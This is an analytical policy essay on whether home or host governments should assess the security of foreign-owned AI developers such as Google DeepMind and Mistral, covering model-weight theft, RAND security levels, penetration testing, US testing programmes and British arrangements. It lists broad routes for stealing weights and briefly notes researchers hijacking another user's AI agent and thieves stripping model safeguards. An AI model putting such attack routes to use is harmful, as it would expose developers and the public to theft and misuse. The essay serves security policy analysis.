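# Which Government Should Assess the Security of Multinational and Foreign-Owned AI Developers

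## What a security assessment reveals, and which states can claim to carry it out

Companies that build advanced AI models often have staff, owners or investors in more than one country. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent. Mistral is French and has American investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are American and employ researchers in London. All of them hold assets that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and more than one government has reason to ask how well the companies protect those assets.

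A security assessment is an outside check of how well a developer protects its models, code, networks and premises, and may include a simulated attack. Two governments usually have the strongest claim to carry it out. The home government is that of the country where the company that ultimately owns or controls the developer is based. The host government is that of a country where a foreign-owned developer has staff, premises or computers. For Google DeepMind, the home country is the United States and the host country is Britain. The choice between them matters because anyone who checks a developer's defences thoroughly also learns how to get past them.

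### What there is to protect

An AI developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights would need only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that the thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

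Frontier weights run to terabytes, so their theft is easier to spot than the theft of a document, but copies still spread. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

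Code and know-how are harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes them as scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a thief could learn some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An office that holds no weights can therefore still be worth breaking into. This affects how much a host government can claim to protect when a developer keeps its weights abroad.

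A full assessment also covers staff, suppliers and buildings, including personnel vetting, the cleaning contract and the door locks. RAND's study of model weights lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine groups. Several groups involve hacking, but the list also includes bribery, extortion, planting a spy among job applicants, tampering with equipment before delivery, and reading the stray signals that computers emit. An assessor who examined only the network would miss many of these. Eight of the 38 are probably open only to states. RAND also found that heavy spending against one kind of attack does not protect against the others.

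RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attacker they would probably stop. Level 1 holds off amateurs, and level 2 holds off professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should defeat most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year. Level 5 should defeat most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder the strongest states.

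At levels 4 and 5, the attacker is an intelligence service or a group with comparable money, skill and patience. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the strongest such attacker as an operation equal to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard, which security staff from several American developers helped shape, aims to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

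### Three depths of assessment, and what the assessor takes away

The shallowest kind is a document audit. The assessor reads security policies, network diagrams, lists of who may access the model weights, incident logs and supplier contracts, and interviews staff about them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors also see governance records, training processes and the allocation of computing power. It grades audits on a four-step scale of assurance. On the lowest step, the auditor relies on what the company supplies. An auditor on the highest step could rule out serious deception, but the top two steps are not yet feasible. A document audit therefore tests a developer's account of its defences more than the defences themselves. It also exposes sensitive information. RAND's level 3 calls for a risk register, a running list of the weaknesses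 the security team knows about, which would be a very useful starting point for a foreign intelligence officer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive documents only on site, to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement.

A penetration test goes further, with hired hackers trying to break into agreed systems for an agreed period. RAND expects mandatory outside reviews from level 2, and continuous penetration testing, including of buildings, from level 3. The assessor learns which flaws are unpatched, which accounts have more access than they should, and which small faults combine into a way in. Most of this information stops being useful once the developer fixes the faults. But knowledge of a flaw in a product that thousands of other organisations also use, such as a cloud service or a network switch, remains useful if the product's maker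 is unaware of it. An assessor who works for an intelligence agency then has to decide whether to tell the maker.

The most thorough kind of assessment simulates an attack by a state-level attacker. The testers choose their own route and may combine ordinary hacking with a false job application, a compromised supplier and a night-time break-in. RAND's benchmarks for this testing become much more demanding at higher security levels. Level 3 requires an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and its tests must cover malicious insiders. Level 4 adds experience dealing with intelligence agencies and repeated manual and automated attempts to steal the weights. At level 5, the testers also look for previously undiscovered vulnerabilities.

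An assessment team that breaks in successfully has a proven route from the street to the model weights. It knows which employees let it in, how long the defenders took to notice, and which alarms failed to go off. It probably also has the names of everyone with access, the people a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit first. Patches do not make this knowledge obsolete, because buildings, staff and network layouts change slowly. A successful break-in is strong evidence of weakness, but a failed one is only modest evidence of strength, because a team working for a few weeks cannot match 1,000 people working for years. Developers and governments may forget this limit when they quote a good result.

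### Testing a model is a different task

Most of the public argument about governments and AI developers concerns model testing, or probing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A tester can do much of this through an ordinary interface, without knowing anything about the developer's network. Model testing is easily confused with security assessment. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, defines third-party evaluation to cover a model's capabilities, safety properties and "security posture" together. But a model could pass every test of its safeguards on the same day that a thief copied its weights from a badly guarded server. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditing, similarly argue that model tests alone cannot settle a company's security claims, since harm can arise from a model it has never released.

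The American programme of 2026 is a form of model testing. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part voluntarily (Rozen and Godoy, *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*). In June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and gave the National Security Agency a central role (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). The administration does not plan to publish the resulting framework, and the agency's director decides which models the framework covers (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). None of these accounts describes the government attacking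 a developer's own network.

### Four grounds for a claim

A state can point to four kinds of connection with a developer: it incorporated the company, its nationals own or control it, the staff and computers are on its soil, or its public buys the product. Each gives the state different powers. Incorporation gives it authority over the company as a legal person, and international courts also give weight to incorporation. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice refused to let Belgium bring a claim for Belgian shareholders in a company formed in Canada. Ownership carries less weight in those courts but matters a great deal in practice, because a government that can give orders to the parent can usually get what it wants from the subsidiary. Only location, by itself, lets officials enter the developer's premises. Sales let a government set conditions for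 its own market and exclude a firm that refuses them.

| Ground | Google DeepMind | Mistral | London office of an American lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Britain for the original company, United States for its owners | France | United States for the parent; a British subsidiary typically employs the staff |
| Ownership or control | Alphabet (United States) | Founders and investors; American investors hold under 30 percent, according to its chief executive | The American parent |
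| Staff and premises | London headquarters; large teams in California | Mainly Paris, with offices abroad | Some researchers in London, most staff in the United States |
| Where the weights are | Not public | Not public for closed models; anyone can download the open ones | Not public |
| Sale to the public | Britain, the EU, the United States and beyond | The same | The same |
| Home government | United States | France | United States |
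| Main host government | Britain | Any state outside France where it has staff, premises or computers | Britain |

Google DeepMind includes people who work for different legal entities on two continents. Google bought DeepMind Technologies, an English company, in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group centred in California. A British power over the English company would not cover the Californian staff, and it might not cover the model weights either if they are stored in a Google data centre outside Britain.

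Mistral's case looks simpler. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that American investors held less than 30 percent of the company, and that it had preferred European money but could not find enough. The Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing computer chips, bought about 11 percent in 2025. Share percentages do not settle who controls a company, since a minority investor can hold board seats or vetoes, but nothing in these figures makes the United States Mistral's home government. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them, so an assessor would be left to examine Mistral's closed models, unreleased models and code.

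The London office is the hardest case for a host government. Its staff might have only remote access to the weights, with every copy on a server in the United States. Thiergart and colleagues would require that arrangement at level 5. Each enclave that holds weights would sit inside one building, and other offices would follow the same physical security rules and join a wider isolated network over encrypted links. A British assessor could then examine the screens, the staff and the London end of the link, but not the servers that hold the weights.

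### Whose permission an assessor needs

Under international law, a state may often legislate about conduct abroad that affects it, but its officials may not use their powers on another state's territory without that state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit in the *Lotus* case of 1927. So the United States can order Alphabet to produce files that its British subsidiary holds, because Alphabet is under American jurisdiction, but American officials cannot use that order to search the London office.

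How much permission a foreign assessor needs depends on the method. If a developer sends documents abroad for an audit, its own agreement is generally enough, unless the host state restricts the export of what they contain. Officials who want to inspect premises need the firm's permission and should also have the host state's consent. States disagree over whether a private invitation is enough when foreign officials only ask questions and compel nobody. That disagreement matters little for a simulated break-in, because the host state would need to be warned anyway. Without warning, British police and cyber defenders, for example, could not tell an American test team from a real intruder.

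Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, remote testing is a crime unless someone entitled to authorise the access has done so. If a developer rents its servers, the tester may need authorisation from the cloud company as well as the developer, and if the servers are in a third country, that country's law applies too. A private testing firm avoids some of the difficulty because its staff exercise no state power, but it needs the same authorisations.

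### The candidate agencies and their record

These are the bodies that could plausibly take part:

- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States: a Commerce Department team that tests models under voluntary agreements.
- National Security Agency (NSA), United States: the signals intelligence service, which breaks into foreign networks and helps to defend American ones.
- Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), United States: the civilian cyber-defence agency.
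- AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain: a civilian government body that researches and tests AI models.
- National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain: the national authority on cyber defence, and part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, which gives foreign firms a reason to distrust it.
- ANSSI, France: the national cybersecurity agency, which sits under the prime minister and has no spying role.
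- INESIA, France: a national institute for evaluating AI, launched in 2025, that links existing bodies, ANSSI among them.
- AI Office, EU: the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act on general-purpose models, with legal powers over firms that sell in the EU.
- ENISA, EU: the cybersecurity agency, which mainly advises and coordinates member states.

There is no public record of any of them testing a foreign-owned AI developer's own defences against a state-grade attack. Such a test would probably be secret, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none has taken place. Still, without a record, nobody outside government can point to a working precedent.

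The nearest cases concern models and products. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with AISI on safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025, and gave the British government unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems, models with the guardrails removed and internal policy guidance. That is unusually deep access for a foreign agency, and it shows that an American developer will share confidential material with a recipient it trusts. But AISI learned little from this work about who could reach OpenAI's weights or how. The same article describes researchers who combined software flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. They were testing a product, which is different from a penetration test of the company.

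AISI has a similar relationship with Google DeepMind. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a new research agreement that builds on two years of joint work, including model testing. Its first topics include monitoring the written reasoning of models. Google DeepMind (2025) also names private firms that test its models, among them Apollo Research and Dreadnode. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister said that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

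Britain has come closer to addressing developers' own defences in its research. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) announced a joint programme of the science ministry, AISI and the NCSC on protecting model weights in large computing centres, using measures such as tighter control of data leaving a network and hardware that shields a model while it runs. Officials asked developers and suppliers from any country to describe the threats they feared and the defences they used, but told them to keep the answers general and leave out sensitive security details. The proposed pilots would test new protections in a controlled environment, away from any developer's live network.

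## The case for the home government

One argument for having a developer's home government assess its security is that this government can share secrets with the company, access its central systems and give orders to its parent. It also has the most to lose if another state steals the model weights.

### What a home government can offer

To simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service, testers need to know how that service works. Much of that knowledge is classified, including which companies the service has targeted, what tools it has used elsewhere and which suppliers it has penetrated. An agency that wants to act on this knowledge usually has to tell someone inside the company, and that person needs a security clearance. The American government normally clears only its own citizens, and it clears a company only after examining who owns it. A firm under foreign ownership must first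 put legal barriers between its owners and the secret work, so an American-owned lab has fewer steps to complete.

AI labs recruit from all over the world, so the engineers who run the servers that hold the weights might not have security clearances. Officials can partly get around this by telling a lab what to do without saying why, for example to replace a certain piece of equipment by Friday.

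Intelligence files also help with hiring. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has been in contact with the applicant. The company's home government may know. RAND lists planted employees as one of the routes to the weights, and network testing would not catch them.

A developer's defences also depend on systems that its parent runs. Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's chips in Google's data centres. A team that could test only the London office might find a weakness in a Google login system but could not trace the fault to its source or check that Google had repaired it everywhere. The American government has jurisdiction over Alphabet, so Congress could require access to all of these systems and give an agency power to order repairs across the group. Congress has not done so. The policy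 consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order cannot create new mandatory duties for companies. The government cannot force them to hand over even their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation.

The home government also has a strong motive to test thoroughly. If a rival state copied an American developer's weights, the United States would lose a commercial lead and probably a military one. A thief who removed the safeguards could also use the model against hospitals or power grids anywhere, so Britain has an interest in the security of Google's weights even if every copy is in America. But the loss of the lead would fall mainly on the home country, so its government has little reason to accept an assessment that overstates the developer's security.

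Secrecy also favors the home government. Any government whose testers break in learns a working route to the weights. If only the home government tests, no other state gains such a route through testing, and the home government has less reason than a foreign service to steal the weights. This is probably the strongest argument for having only the home government run simulated attacks. It applies much less to document audits, where the developer can limit what the assessor takes away.

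### The American scheme tests models

The United States has gone furthest in putting a home government's security agencies to work on AI, but their task is to test models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 required the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA) to design the testing scheme within 60 days. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

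Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and set the threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never see the measurements behind the decision. Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objecting that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the designation.

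Under section 3(b), the voluntary part, a developer may ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end at the first limited release, which may come well before the public launch. Trump had rejected an earlier version with a 90-day window.

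Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. These conditions matter because an agency with access to an unreleased model becomes a target, and its employees could leak what they see. The order does not specify what the conditions require and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer would have to rely on any separate agreement it signed. The American law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms of such agreements closely before joining. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

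None of this covers a developer's own defences. Section 1 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order does not set up inspections of the companies that hold it. Officials who followed section 3 exactly could learn how dangerous a stolen model would be without learning how easily it could be stolen. Knowing the danger would still help an assessor decide which developers to examine first.

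Ropes & Gray also thought the scheme could drive American and foreign AI industries apart, because sending a model to an American signals intelligence agency for classified evaluation may raise national security concerns in a foreign developer's home country. These concerns would be greater for a security assessment, which exposes the developer's own weak points.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, signed on 5 May 2026, predate the order and put a civilian agency in charge. They allow the government to evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and carry out related research, according to Axios. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's new directives. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that developers may supply versions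 with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreement with Google DeepMind lets an agency of its owner's country test models that the London-based company helped to build, alongside the testing that Britain's AISI already does.

The agreements are a weak foundation for a more intrusive role because they are voluntary and concern models. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as director after four days, shortly before Chris Fall took over. A developer that discloses its security weaknesses needs to know who will be responsible for that information next year.

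### What the bills in Congress would add

Three bills would give the American government firmer powers over frontier developers, but none was law in early December 2026. Only one, the FRONTIER Act, has detailed public provisions on the security of model weights. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

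The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would apply its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, counting affiliated companies, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. A developer with reason to believe that someone had gained unauthorised access to its weights would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Fines for breaking these rules could reach $1 million a day.

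An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its framework. The auditor could see records, staff and systems, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking. Unlike the executive order, the audit would examine the developer's own defences. But it would judge the developer against its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily unless the government's minimum was demanding. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed private organisation to judge at least every six months whether their protections against catastrophic risk were adequate. The bill's definition of that risk includes how a developer stores a model, which gives the organisation a reason to look at security.

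The bill covers any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, wherever its owners are. A foreign-owned company above the thresholds would face the same duties as an American one. It would also have to register, list its American offices and, if privately held, name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. If Mistral met the thresholds, it would have to name ASML. Officials could learn from the registration who might influence a foreign developer, but they would not gain access to its headquarters.

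The SAFE AI Act would put the government closer to developers' daily work. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. By working on site every day, the evaluators would also notice security practices, such as who leaves doors open and how staff reach the servers. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

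Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations for verification, while the SAFE AI Act uses government testers. Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills mainly in terms of model risk and mention no special rules for foreign-owned developers.

A House bill described by Cybersecurity Dive addresses developers' defences more directly. It would have the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency that reports to Congress, examine the security measures protecting model weights. Unlike the NSA, the office usually publishes its work. But it normally audits federal programmes, and would have to borrow or hire people able to imitate an attacker with a state's capabilities.

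### The French version

Mistral is the clearest case for assessment by the home government, because French officials could examine its headquarters without another state's consent. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would be the natural assessor. Its parent body, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, also oversees the handling of state secrets. ANSSI works with French spy services but does no spying of its own. It would therefore have less reason than the NSA or GCHQ to keep quiet about a flaw in widely used software.

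ANSSI already has legal authority to check the security of some companies. French law lets the government designate certain operators as vital to the nation. At the prime minister's request, these operators must submit their information systems to security checks by ANSSI, another state service or an approved private firm, and must pay for them. The list of operators is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mistral is on it. If Mistral is not, adding the company may be the simplest way for France to make an assessment compulsory.

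INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, brings together ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government team of data specialists. Its members can test what Mistral's models do and how well their safeguards hold, but only ANSSI has experience of examining a company's defences. A short summary of ANSSI's annual review (ANSSI, 2026) lists AI among the main subjects of its work in 2025 but does not mention Mistral. There is no public evidence that ANSSI has simulated an attack on the company.

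France cannot fully assess Mistral's security on its own where Mistral depends on foreign suppliers. If Mistral keeps a closed model on an American company's cloud service, ANSSI can examine Mistral's account and settings, but it needs the American company's cooperation to examine the machines that run the service.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code, because that would create a dependency almost impossible to reverse. According to The Decoder, he also claimed that Mistral's models and Chinese ones could find the same flaws. Mensch was talking about military code, but his argument is also relevant to who should assess AI developers, because assessors increasingly use AI to search for weaknesses. A home agency that relies on a foreign model brings a foreign company into the assessment,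 and depending on how the model runs, that company might see the code, the flaws, or both.

The worry about dependency is reasonable, because an army that gets used to having a model check every change to its code would be badly exposed if the supplier withdrew it. De Mooy notes that an American export order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. But Mensch sells a competing product, so his claim that other models do equally well is worth testing. If he is right, France loses little by choosing its own model, but otherwise refusing Mythos would leave flaws in French military code that a foreign service with a better model might find. France could run Mythos and a French model on code of low sensitivity and compare the results before deciding.

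### Favouritism, feuds and secrecy

A government may be too lenient with a company it wants to succeed. Trump said he rejected the 90-day draft because he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead. France has a similar conflict of interest, since its state investment bank, Bpifrance, holds shares in Mistral and President Macron has publicly urged people to use Mistral's chatbot. Officials in either country might hesitate to report that a company's defences were poor, especially just before a large sale or share offering.

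The American evidence concerns delays to model releases, however, and security assessments involve a different trade-off. A government that wants its champion to win also wants to stop rivals from copying its models, so leniency about theft would undermine its own aim. Home governments also sometimes criticise their largest companies in public. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service and that its security culture was inadequate. This is direct evidence about a company's defences, although it came after an attack had succeeded. The Department of Homeland Security then dismissed the board's members in January 2025, which shows how easily a government can remove a critical assessor. An agency with a fixed legal mandate, outside the ministry that promotes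 the industry, would be harder to silence.

Open conflict between a government and a developer is a more serious difficulty. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful military uses of its models, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

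The dispute was about how the military could use models, and nobody alleged that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal. The dispute matters for security assessments because the NSA is part of the same department. If the NSA tested Anthropic's defences, an agency under the official who had blacklisted the company would learn its weak points in detail. Anthropic might reasonably fear that the department would use the findings as leverage, or cite an ordinary flaw as proof that the label was right.

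Supporters of assessment by the home government can point out that one department's quarrel with Anthropic did not end all cooperation. In May, after the designation, a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was continuing under updated terms. That is a useful precedent for civilian model testing, but it does not show whether Anthropic would let the NSA attack its network. A law could assign the assessment to a civilian agency, with NSA specialists on loan, and forbid the use of its findings in procurement or unrelated disputes. Without such a law, a developer in conflict with its government has good reason to offer documents but withhold access.

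Secrecy is the objection that matters most to other countries. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If a home government withheld its security assessments too, Britain could host a major American-owned developer without learning that the developer's London office was easy to enter. A European government could buy a model without knowing whether a rival state already had the weights.

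Some of that secrecy is necessary, more so in a security assessment than in model testing, because a full report would help an attacker. But a government can publish the result and keep the details secret. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the American government published the thresholds that applied to companies and kept its assessment methods classified. She argues that officials should disclose the existence, duration and outcome of model reviews and classify only specific technical findings. For a security assessment, the equivalent might be to disclose the date, the type of test and the RAND security level the developer reached.

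A published security level would help buyers and allied governments, but they could not check it without seeing the evidence behind it, and the home government has a commercial reason to make its companies look safe. British officials also could not learn from a single grade which security weaknesses at a company's London offices needed fixing. They would need the home government to share its findings, or they would have to carry out their own assessment.

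## The case for the host government

Google DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, where British officials could inspect buildings and question staff without another state's permission. The British government is also accountable to a public that a theft could harm, and it has less of a stake in the company's success than the United States does. These are strong reasons for Britain to assess the London operation, but weaker reasons for it to assess Google's whole network.

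### Buildings, staff and the public

British inspectors could visit the London office often and without warning, unlike a team from Washington, whose visits would be rare and announced in advance. This matters because a building's security depends on everyday practices, such as whether staff hold doors open for others and which contractors have passes. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic security service MI5, already advises British organisations on protecting buildings and screening staff.

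MI5 also watches foreign intelligence officers in Britain, so it is more likely than an American agency to know that one of them has approached a researcher who lives in London. Many of DeepMind's foreign staff could pass British vetting, which depends mainly on how long a person has lived in the country, whereas American clearances normally go only to citizens. But the standard British check usually requires about five years' residence, so it would reveal little about a researcher who arrived recently. The government also vets mainly people who need access to its own secrets, so ministers would have to extend the system to cover a private laboratory.

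If thieves used a stolen model against British services, British ministers, not American officials, would have to explain to Parliament what they had done to prevent it. But British inspectors have no authority over a data centre in Oregon, and a theft there could do Britain the same harm.

Britain has less reason than the United States to hide a weakness at Google. Alphabet's profits go mostly to investors elsewhere, and a critical report would not embarrass a British national champion. However, ministers do want Google's investment and technology. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* also reports that a coalition including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. If the coalition succeeds, Google might fear that what British assessors learned about its methods would reach a competitor.

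### The memorandum of December 2025

Britain's formal arrangement with the company is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) from DSIT, then the science and technology ministry. DSIT's secretary of state, Liz Kendall, signed it with Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, but the memorandum names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the other party. This helps Britain because an English subsidiary could not promise access to systems that its American parent runs.

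The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force, and runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. Much of it concerns using Google's AI in public services and scientific research. On security, Google promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, more exchange of technical information and joint research. The text sets no deadline for access, so Google could hand over a model after launch without clearly breaking its promise.

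The memorandum does not let British officials examine how Google protects its own weights, networks or offices, and it has no confidentiality clause. Its only terms on handling information require both sides to obey privacy law and to make a separate agreement before they exchange personal data. Those terms would not protect security information such as a list of unpatched servers. The memorandum leaves room for other, binding agreements, so AISI and Google may have confidentiality terms elsewhere.

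When the UK government asked industry for ideas on protecting model weights, it warned that the Freedom of Information Act might apply to the answers. Confidentiality would matter much more in a security assessment, and it would depend partly on which British agency did the work. The Act has exemptions for national security and commercial secrets, but a ministry has to apply them case by case. The Act does not cover GCHQ, which includes the NCSC. Information about a developer's weaknesses would therefore be safer from public requests at the NCSC, but an intelligence agency would hold it.

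DSIT, AISI and the NCSC have a joint research programme on protecting model weights, which could produce methods that a future British assessor would use. Its eight research areas include better monitoring of the fast links between AI chips, where a thief might move weights unnoticed, and technical locks that stop unauthorised copies from running. But the programme gives officials no right to inspect a company.

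### AISI's record and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

AISI has tested Google's most capable models since the institute began in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Gemini, and that it tells the companies what it finds so they can fix the problems. A British agency has therefore shown that it will look for faults in an American company's products and handle them discreetly.

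All of that work is model testing. The New York Times reports that AISI has no regulatory power and that companies do not tell its researchers how they train their top models. Companies that withhold this information are unlikely to volunteer their network diagrams. Some of AISI's roughly 100 staff come from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. This experience would help in planning a simulated attack, but it might also make a foreign developer wonder where the results would go.

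A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much AISI depends on the company's choices. Google released the model on 25 March and called it experimental, but within days offered it to all its free users. Twenty-two days after the release, it published a short model card, a document on how a company built and tested a model. A fuller version on 28 April mentioned outside testers but did not name them. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that Google had not answered Fortune's direct questions about AISI's part in the testing.

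Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August calling the delay a breach of trust (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI. It then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model.

Google had made the relevant promises at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), which Britain hosted jointly with South Korea. Signatories agreed to disclose publicly whether governments had taken part in testing their models. They also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies, including "their respective home governments or appointed body", which for Google suggests the US government. The parliamentarians therefore had a good case that Google should have named its testers sooner. They had a weaker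 case that it was obliged to give AISI the model before launch, because nothing in the commitments gave Britain, as host government, a right to see it first.

In July 2025 an MP asked the government whether Google had kept the Seoul promises. The junior minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected every signatory to keep them and that AISI was in discussions with all major developers (Clark (2025), in *Google*). Clark did not say whether Google had kept them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ministers who needed Google's goodwill for the next model had a reason to be polite, though the reply does not prove this was the motive.

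Late access would be a bigger problem in a security assessment than in model testing. If testers find a dangerous ability a week after launch, the company can still restrict it. But a thief can copy the weights as soon as training ends, months before the public hears of the model. An assessor who waited for the launch would miss the period when the weights were most valuable to a rival.

### The promised law

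Britain's government planned to replace this goodwill with legal duties. It told a parliamentary committee that it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). By February 2025, according to TIME, ministers had reportedly delayed those plans to align more closely with the Trump administration. Clark was asked that July about statutory powers for AISI and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

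Britain still had no frontier AI bill in November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to access models. The committee also noted that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since Parliament could impose duties on the English company and its London premises even if Alphabet objected.

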